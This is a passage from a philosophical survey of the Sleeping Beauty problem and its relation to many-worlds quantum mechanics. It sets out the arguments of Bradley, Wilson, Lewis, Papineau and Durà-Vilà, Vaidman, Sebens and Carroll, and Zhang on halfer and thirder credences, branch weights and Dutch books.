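Bradley replaces the theorem with a non-mathematical fact: whether the number of stars visible on Monday night will be odd or even. Beauty has credence 1/2 in each. The researchers wake her only on Monday if the number is odd, and on both days if it is even. If she answers 1/2 on waking, learning that it is Monday raises her credence in an odd number to 2/3, so being told the day would give her evidence about how many stars will appear that night. Wilson called the same result crazy in the case of a coin.

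Several arguments for 1/3 still seem to apply. The long-run argument does if the number is even on about half of all nights. Ackermans's argument from dreams would too, provided the researchers erased Monday's memories in either case. Bradley also cites an argument by Cian Dorr, in which the researchers wake Beauty on both days whatever happens, but use a weaker drug after Heads, so that on Tuesday her memories of Monday return after a minute. At first she considers four possibilities equally likely. If the minute passes and no memories return, she rules out Tuesday after Heads and has credence 1/3 in each of the rest. The choice of drug could instead depend on the stars. Bradley rejects Dorr's argument, because Beauty in the original puzzle could never learn that it was Tuesday and the coin had landed Heads. But he argues that Wilson would have to reject all such arguments while keeping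 Elga's.

In fact Elga's argument itself barely needs changing. Suppose Beauty judges that whether it is Monday has no bearing on the stars. Then

Cr(Odd | Monday) = 1/2,

and the rest of Elga's argument gives 1/3 as before. A plain judgement of irrelevance has replaced the Principal Principle.

Wilson could reply that the known chance rules out a credence of 2/3 about the coin, while nothing rules it out about the stars. But this shows at most that 1/2 is permissible on waking. It gives Beauty no reason to accept that the day is evidence about the stars. Wilson's explanation of the shift also seems to apply to the stars case, since there too it might be Tuesday, and Beauty's being awake would then be evidence for an even number. He still needs to explain why the possibility of such evidence should matter only when her starting credence came from a chance.

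### God's coins

In God's Gambling Game, Wilson adds chance to the quantum case, which gives another way to test his distinction. Whenever someone measures a spin, God tosses a coin to choose Up or Down and creates a branch with that outcome. Then he tosses another coin. If it lands Heads he stops, and if it lands Tails he creates a second branch with the other outcome.

The first branch corresponds to Monday, because God creates it either way, and the second to Tuesday. An observer who knows that God plays this game, but hasn't looked at the result, could be on the only branch, the first of two or the second of two. By Elga's reasoning, the observer should assign each possibility a credence of 1/3, so the observer's credence that there are two branches rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

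Wilson accepts this, but denies that it supports the theory that God plays the game. Suppose an observer has credence 1/100 in the game and 99/100 in ST. After the measurement, his credence in the game is still 1/100, but two thirds of that, rather than half, now goes to two branches. His credence that God made two branches rises only from 1/200 to 1/150. Similarly, Wilson says, if Beauty suspects the researchers of lying about the procedure, waking gives her no evidence that, for example, their coin was fair.

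This has an unwelcome consequence like the one in the stars case. If the observer began with credence 1/2 in each theory, after the measurement he has credence 1/2 in ST and 1/6 in each of the three positions in the game. Learning that he was on the first branch God made would rule out one of these positions and raise his credence in ST to 3/5, even though both theories include a first branch.

Bradley's Indecisive God tosses only one coin, before creating anything. If it lands Heads, he makes a world in which ST is true, and if it lands Tails, one in which EQM is true. Here chance decides between the theories, so Bradley thinks Wilson must let Wombat's credence in EQM rise to 2/3 once Wombat has made a measurement. If every branch counted equally, the support for EQM would grow with each further measurement, because a single toss settles the theory for good, whereas in the Gambling Game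 God tosses again for each measurement. Bradley finds it inexplicable that the evidence for EQM should depend on whether God tossed a coin or had a clear intention all along. He calls the difference between the two games insignificant.

But the difference matters to Elga's argument. That argument requires a position like Monday, which exists whichever way the coin lands, and a position like Tuesday, which exists only after Tails. Indecisive God seems to contain neither. Under EQM the measurement produces an Up branch and a Down branch together, and neither is the one that would have existed anyway. The stage before the measurement exists on both theories, but Wombat knows that it is over. By Bradley's own selection argument, if he learns that he is on an Up branch, he learns something that had probability 1/2 on either theory, and the same is true of Down. Nothing he could learn about his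 position would rule out ST in the way that learning it is Tuesday rules out Heads. So the known chance can fix his credence in ST at 1/2 given Up and at 1/2 given Down. His credence is then 1/2 before he looks, so Wilson doesn't have to accept a shift.

A stronger principle about chance would force one. Thomas derives 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty from a version of the Principal Principle for people whose evidence picks out exactly one position in every world it leaves open. Suppose one applies it to Wombat when he sees Up. The remaining possibilities are ST with the outcome Up, which had a chance of 1/4, and EQM, which had a chance of 1/2. Each contains one observer who sees Up, so his credence in ST should be

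(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

The same holds for Down, so his credence should be 1/3 before he looks. But the principle conflicts with the Born rule when it is applied to branches in this way. If Up has a weight of 9/10, the principle gives credences in the ratio 9 : 1 : 10 : 10 to ST with Up, ST with Down, the Up branch of EQM and the Down branch of EQM. The two branches of EQM get equal credence despite their unequal weights. Anyone who accepts the Born rule already has to reject this use of the principle.

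Wilson's solution is still awkward. Suppose God also tosses a coin to pick the outcome he would show if he made only one branch. If he then chooses EQM, he makes both branches and ignores the pick. A branch with the picked outcome exists on both theories, and a branch with the other outcome exists only on EQM. Elga's argument applies again, and Wombat's credence in ST falls to 1/3. The toss would then affect how strongly a measurement supports EQM even though it changes nothing if EQM is true, and Bradley could fairly call that inexplicable too.

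The comparison suggests a different way to distinguish Beauty from Wombat. Monday occurs on both of Beauty's hypotheses, but no branch occurs on both of Wombat's. A thirder could then answer 1/3 about the stars as well and still deny that measurements automatically support EQM. Ackermans's argument fits this pattern, since it relies on Tuesday occurring even after Heads, with Beauty asleep, whereas under ST there is no second branch. But this would keep Wilson's conclusion about EQM and give up his view that chance makes the difference.

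### A defence from many-worlds physics

The manuscript of Wilson's *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* dates from some months after Bradley's reply appeared online, but Wilson doesn't discuss the stars or Indecisive God in it. He says that the number of observers a theory predicts doesn't seem relevant to whether one should believe the theory. This fits his earlier position, but doesn't explain why the number of wakings should matter for a coin and not for the stars.

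Joppe Widstam tries to explain it in a master's thesis in mathematics. Widstam (2020), in *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty*, assumes that EQM is true and that the coin toss is a quantum event. Heads and Tails then both occur, on branches of equal weight, and all three of Beauty's wakings exist. When she wonders how the coin landed, she is really wondering which branch she is on. Widstam makes the credence in a branch proportional to its weight multiplied by the number of wakings on it:

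Cr(Heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3.

The number of stars is different, because an odd number and an even number don't each occur on their own branch. Beauty doesn't know which it is, some of the wakings she considers possible don't exist, and her credence stays at 1/2. Not knowing whether EQM or ST is true is ignorance of the same kind, so EQM isn't automatically confirmed. Widstam thus replaces Wilson's distinction between chancy and non-chancy cases with one between cases that involve branching and cases that don't.

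Widstam also answers Bradley's complaint that the other arguments for 1/3 would have to fail. He agrees with Bradley about Dorr's drugs and the coloured paper. Against the long-run argument, he points out that a third of all wakings will follow Heads whether Beauty's credence in a single experiment is 1/2 or 1/3, so the frequency can't decide between them. He accepts that learning "Monday" is evidence about the stars, on the ground that it bears on how many wakings there are. (The thesis reverses the resulting figures, giving 1/3 to an odd number and 2/3 to an even one.)

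Widstam's proposal gives Wilson's distinction a physical basis, but it makes the answer to a puzzle about a coin depend on whether EQM is true, which Wombat doesn't know, whereas Wilson's argument for 1/3 is meant to work whatever the right account of quantum mechanics is. The formula also gives each Tails waking the full weight of its branch. A halfer who accepts EQM could divide that weight between the two wakings instead, which would give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 again.

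## Must someone who accepts many worlds answer one half?

Automatic confirmation is a problem for people who don't know whether EQM is true. The question for someone already certain of EQM is whether this commits her to answering 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty. Peter J. Lewis argued in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007) that it does, and his argument is largely about what she should believe before a measurement. David Papineau and Víctor Durà-Vilà disagreed, and the exchange ran until 2009, four years before Wilson's paper appeared online.

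### Two certain wakings

Peter J. Lewis starts with a simplified experiment that has no coin. On Sunday, the researchers tell Beauty that they will wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. He compares her to a blindfolded observer who is certain of EQM and measures a spin, with Up and Down equally weighted. When Beauty wakes, she remembers Sunday but doesn't know which day it is, just as the observer remembers starting the measurement but doesn't know afterward which branch she is on. Beauty should therefore give each day a credence of 1/2, and the observer should do the same for each result.

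The two cases therefore match afterwards, but they don't seem to match beforehand. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that she will wake on both Monday and Tuesday. Yet Everettians say that before the measurement the observer should have credence 1/2 in seeing Up, although she knows that one of her successors will see Up and another will see Down. Simon Saunders and Wallace defend this by arguing that a person about to branch is uncertain about what will happen to her. The physicist Lev Vaidman thinks she isn't, but should act as if she were. Papineau and Greaves take the 1/2 to measure how much she cares about one successor relative to the other. Peter J. Lewis claims that any defence that works for the observer should also work for Beauty, because their situations have the same structure. He takes no side on whether any of these defences works.

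If so, an Everettian has to treat the two cases alike. If she gives the observer Beauty's credences, the observer is certain beforehand that she will see Up and certain that she will see Down. Peter J. Lewis considers this fatal to EQM, because quantum mechanics is supposed to predict results with probabilities between 0 and 1. If she instead gives Beauty the observer's credences, then on Sunday Beauty has credence 1/2 in waking on Monday and 1/2 in waking on Tuesday, as if a coin were going to pick one of the two days. Lewis admits that this is very counterintuitive.

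Now he puts the original coin back. After Heads, Beauty wakes on Monday. After Tails, she should reason as if a second fair coin picked the day, which gives

Cr(Heads, Monday) = 1/2, Cr(Tails, Monday) = 1/4, Cr(Tails, Tuesday) = 1/4.

In this two-coin version, Beauty expects to wake exactly once however the first coin lands. Waking therefore can't favour Tails, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. Wilson thinks the same holds for Everettians who deny that there is any uncertainty before branching. They still say one should act exactly as if there were, and for Beauty this includes being willing to bet on Heads at even odds when she wakes.

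Bradley accepts this conclusion and answers 1/2. Peter J. Lewis presented it as a problem for anyone who wants to accept both EQM and the more popular answer of 1/3. He later assigned, in *Credence and self-location* (2010), a credence of 1/2 to Heads but 1/3 to the centred proposition that the coin landed Heads and it is Monday.

### Are days like branches?

Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian* (2009), reply that the spin measurement produces two branches of reality, each with one result, while the simplified experiment has a single branch that contains both wakings. Everettians have a reason to use credences below 1 only when the future really branches, so Beauty should be certain on Sunday that she will wake on both days. There is then no reason to imagine a second coin after Tails, and an Everettian can answer 1/3 for the same reasons as anyone else.

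In his rejoinder, *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà* (2008), Peter J. Lewis questioned how deep this difference is. The underlying physics contains no branching, since branches emerge only on a large scale, through decoherence. He argued that both cases involve a single world and an agent who is unsure where in it she is. He added that even if the metaphysics differs, this shouldn't matter, because he had constructed the cases to be alike in what the agent knows and doesn't know.

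In *Reply to Lewis*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà grant that the basic physics has no branches. But they argue that decoherence still produces two parts of reality that each behave like an ordinary world, and that nothing similar separates Monday from Tuesday. They also deny that one can work out rational credences without metaphysics. Everyone agrees that on a one-world theory, credences should match the objective chances, which are facts about the world. Everettians take the branch weights to be the objective probabilities. These are 1/2 each for Up and Down, whereas waking on Monday and waking on Tuesday each have probability 1.

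This reply seems right as far as it goes. Two people can be equally ignorant of how two coins landed and still need different credences if they know that one of the coins is biased. Similarly, an observer who is certain of EQM knows that a measurement divides the weight of her branch and that a night's sleep with a memory drug doesn't. So she and Beauty don't know all the same things. But the reply assumes that branch weights are objective probabilities, and Peter J. Lewis could still ask why the weight of a future that is certain to happen should be the probability of anything.

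Wilson's claim that any successful defence would carry over to Beauty is also doubtful. On one view, the observer's 1/2 measures how much she cares about each successor. But even if an Everettian divides her concern between two branches, she has no similar reason to care half as much about Monday just because she will also be awake on Tuesday, since two painful days are worse than one.

Papineau and Durà-Vilà concede that Vaidman's account of an observer's credences might also apply to Beauty. They read him as deriving the observer's credences before the measurement from her successors' ignorance afterwards. If that works, one could perhaps derive Beauty's Sunday credences from her ignorance on waking. They think this would be a reason to reject Vaidman's account, not a reason for Everettians to be halfers, and they note that Vaidman himself is a thirder. Peter J. Lewis did not take up this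 argument because he doubted that they had read Vaidman correctly.

Wilson accuses Papineau and Durà-Vilà of confusing "someone wakes on Monday" with "it is Monday now". In the simplified experiment, the probability that someone wakes on Monday is 1, but when Beauty has just woken, her credence that it is Monday now should be 1/2. The probability that someone sees Up is also 1, but an observer who hasn't looked should have credence 1/2 that she is on the Up branch. Days and branches therefore look alike once we distinguish the two propositions.

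However, Papineau and Durà-Vilà agree that Beauty should have credence 1/2 in "today is Monday" when she wakes. Their dispute with Peter J. Lewis is about her credences on Sunday, when "it is Monday now" is plainly false. They disagree about "I will wake on Monday", which Wilson's distinction doesn't affect. Wilson calls credences before the measurement "beside the point". They are irrelevant to automatic confirmation, which arises after the measurement, but Peter J. Lewis's argument depends on them. Wilson is right, though, that the number of branches explains little by itself. The explanation comes from the second reply's claim about objective probabilities. Wilson's distinction between how a coin lands, which chance decides, and whether a theory is true, which chance doesn't decide, doesn't help here because nobody in this dispute is choosing between theories.

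### One person or two successors

Daniel Peterson suggests another difference. On waking, Beauty doesn't know whether the researchers have already woken her once, whereas an observer who is certain of EQM is sure that there is another branch with another observer on it. Beauty's wakings are also connected, either because they belong to one person or because what happens on Monday can affect Tuesday. Peterson concludes that 1/3 is right for Beauty, but that 1/2 would be right if Tails led to two successors who each woke once.

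Wilson objects that Peterson doesn't explain why this extra uncertainty should affect Beauty's credence about the coin. He also points out that personal identity is vague. A series of cases could start with one person waking twice and end with two distinct people, with very little changing at each step. Somewhere along the series the right credence would have to jump from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the people involved might not know where. The proposal also doesn't avoid the strangest result of the halfer view. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends a similar position, accepts that in some cases a successor who is about to toss a fair coin to decide whether the other successor will be destroyed before waking should have credence 2/3 in Heads.

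In *Qeauty and the books*, Peterson (2011) relies mainly on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair to someone but together guarantee her a loss. Peterson argues that they support 1/3 in the ordinary puzzle and the Everettian's credences in the quantum one. Christopher Hitchcock devised a well-known Dutch book against halfers. Zhang sets it out as follows, apart from a small bonus on each bet.

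| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| At each waking | +10 | −10, twice |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Both bets look fair to someone whose credence in Heads is always 1/2, but she loses 5 either way.

Sebens and Carroll describe Peterson's Dutch book for the quantum case. An observer measures a spin, with equal weights for Up and Down. A second measurement follows on the Up branch only, leaving two Up branches and one Down branch. Someone who counts branches has credence 1/2 in Down after the first measurement and 1/3 after the second. After the first, she accepts a bet that pays 15 for Down and costs 15 for Up. After the second, she accepts a bet that pays 10 for Up and costs 20 for Down. Together, the bets lose her 5 on every branch. Someone who goes by weight keeps her credence in Down at 1/2, so she rejects the second bet.

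The results differ because after Tails, Beauty makes the waking bet twice with the same money, whereas a loss on one branch doesn't reduce her money on another. This casts doubt on Peter J. Lewis's claim that an Everettian Beauty should bet on Heads at even odds whenever she wakes. In his two-coin version, unlike the original experiment, she bets only once after Tails.

It is less clear that this tells us what her credence should be. A halfer can say that a bet at even odds is bad if you will have to make it twice when you lose, whatever the probability. If shared losses did fix the credence, two successors' beliefs about a coin would depend on whether they had a joint bank account. Sebens and Carroll also doubt that a guaranteed loss over time always shows irrationality, because they think someone who expects to be copied can reason well and still be open to such losses.

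### Weighing the wakings

Several years before Peter J. Lewis, Vaidman reached the opposite conclusion. In *Probability and the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*, he imagines an observer who sleeps through a quantum measurement and wakes on each branch without knowing the result. Her credence in being on a branch should be proportional to its "measure of existence", his term for branch weight. He then replaces Beauty's coin with a photon that hits a half-silvered mirror and is reflected on one branch and transmitted on the other. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities, each on a branch of weight 1/2. Nothing else distinguishes them, so she should give each a credence of 1/3.

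Like Widstam later, Vaidman treats Beauty's credence in Heads as a belief about which branch she is on. This removes David Lewis's complaint that she changes her mind without new information, since a belief about her own location can change when she loses track of where she is. Vaidman adds that a quantum coin is the best possible fair coin, so Beauty should give the same answer for an ordinary coin. The argument needs this premise because an ordinary coin toss in a single world may not produce separate Heads and Tails branches for her to weigh.

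Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman (2013), in *The measure of existence of a quantum world and the Sleeping Beauty*, use this approach against Peter J. Lewis. As Zhang reports their argument, a second quantum toss would halve the weight of each Tails waking, but waking the same person on two days does not halve it. In *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014), Vaidman says that thinking in terms of measures of existence makes Peter J. Lewis's error easy to see.

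Sebens and Carroll reach essentially the same rule as Widstam from a different principle. They hold that someone's credence in being one of several observers with identical experiences shouldn't depend on what is happening elsewhere in the universe. From this they derive equal credences for Beauty's two Monday wakings, which are on branches of equal weight. A stronger version of the principle, which also makes each observer's place and time irrelevant, gives equal credences to Monday and Tuesday on the Tails branch, so the three wakings each get 1/3. In general, the credence in a waking is the full weight of its branch divided by the total for all the wakings. Sebens and Carroll compare the original experiment with one in which a second quantum measurement after Tails decides whether Beauty wakes on Monday or Tuesday.

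| Experiment | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Sum | Credence in Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tails wakings on one branch | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| A second measurement picks the day | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The lower row is Peter J. Lewis's two-coin version. His calculation is correct for that experiment, but on this account the puzzle involves a different one. So an Everettian can answer 1/3 if she has a reason to accept the rule. Sebens and Carroll regard their principle as well motivated but not beyond doubt.

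They admit that a credence of 2/3 in Tails looks odd when the Born rule gives 1/2. They reply that Beauty is uncertain about both which branch she is on and which day it is, and that the Born rule covers only the first. Carroll explains in a blog post, *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014), that the puzzle interests cosmologists because they face a similar problem in assigning probabilities in a multiverse. Some quantum branches might contain no life, and others might contain so much that an observer's experiences occur more than once.

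Sebens and Carroll also answer the dilemma about credences before a measurement. They accept that an observer who knows the full quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about until she branches, so they can treat her just as one treats Beauty on Sunday. They argue that this isn't fatal to EQM, because testing a theory requires probabilities only just before the observer looks at the result, when she has already branched but doesn't know which branch she is on.

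For example, suppose she has credence 1/2 that the state she is measuring gives Up a weight of 9/10, and credence 1/2 that it gives Up a weight of 1/10. If she sees Up, her credence in the first state rises to 0.9. She updates her credences in whole theories in the same way, so Sebens and Carroll agree with Bradley and Wilson that EQM gets no automatic advantage over ST.

Decisions are harder, because people have to make them before the measurement. Suppose a bet costs $20 and pays $50 if an evenly weighted measurement gives Down. After the measurement but before seeing the result, each successor will value the bet at $5 and wish the observer had taken it, so it seems reasonable for her to take it. Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that this argument needs a further principle linking what she should do now to what her successors will want. The argument also works only if each successor cares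 solely about her own branch. If they cared about the average wealth of all the successors, for example, the number of branches would also matter.

### Zhang's defence of one half

In March 2026, Zhang argued that 1/2 is the correct answer for both quantum and ordinary coins, and that neither puzzle therefore threatens EQM. Part of Zhang's case about ordinary coins is that thirders confuse how much an outcome counts with how probable it is. If a game pays 1 for Heads and 2 for Tails, about a third of one's winnings will come from Heads, but that doesn't make the probability of Heads 1/3. Zhang also compares thirders to the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who thought the chance of at least one Heads in two tosses was 2/3. He reasoned that the game would stop if the first toss landed Heads, leaving three possibilities (Heads, Tails then Heads, and Tails then Tails), which he treated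 as equally likely.

A thirder can reply that d'Alembert's last two possibilities exclude each other, whereas Beauty's two Tails wakings both happen. His game resembles the experiment in which a second measurement determines the day, and thirders also answer 1/2 in that experiment.

Zhang objects to Elga's argument because, with a toss on Monday night, when Beauty learns that it is Monday she also learns that nobody has tossed the coin yet. For a Sunday toss, Zhang gives David Lewis's figure of 2/3, but deriving that figure requires assuming that the answer on waking is 1/2.

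Zhang's answer to Hitchcock's Dutch book relies on evidential decision theory, on which people should treat their own choices as evidence about other things, including their choices at other times. If Beauty accepts the waking bet today, she has probably accepted it or will accept it on the other day. The bet would therefore cost her 20 after Tails, not 10, so a halfer should refuse it. Zhang adds that a thirder who reasons in this way is open to a different Dutch book, due to Rachael Briggs. But Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, changes the puzzle and constructs a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that a choice can be evidence about what Beauty would do even when her information isn't exactly the same. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) contains another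 betting argument for 1/3, in which Beauty tries to maximise the growth rate of her wealth rather than the expected value of her bets. Betting arguments thus depend heavily on which theory of rational choice one accepts.

Zhang objects that, for a quantum coin, Groisman and colleagues normalise twice, rescaling numbers that already add up to 1. They write down four combinations of day and result, all with the same amplitude. They then delete Tuesday after Heads, when Beauty is asleep, and give 1/3 to each of the three combinations in which she is awake. Zhang replies that a squared amplitude is the probability of a world, not of a waking. The toss splits the world only once, into a Heads world and a Tails world with probability 1/2 each, so Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2.

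Conditionalization normally requires deleting a possibility and rescaling the rest, so the rescaling isn't a mistake in itself. The disagreement is about whether Beauty should ever have counted "Tuesday, asleep" as a possibility, which is also the subject of Ackermans's argument from dreams. Zhang's own figures also go beyond the Born rule, because they depend on the assumption that the two Tails wakings share the probability of the Tails world. Sebens and Carroll cite work by the physicist Don Page showing that the usual form of the Born rule doesn't settle the probabilities when one branch contains several observers who can't tell which of them they are.

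Zhang's figures also conflict with the Born rule once Beauty learns that it is Monday. She then knows that she is at the only Monday waking on either a Heads branch or a Tails branch, and the branches have equal weight. The Born rule does cover this kind of case, and it gives Heads a credence of 1/2, whereas Zhang's figures give 2/3. A credence of 2/3 would be correct in the two-coin version, because only half of the Tails weight there belongs to a branch on which she wakes on Monday, but in the actual experiment all of it does. An Everettian halfer could keep the credence at 1/2 by giving up conditionalization, as double halfers do, but Zhang explicitly retains it.
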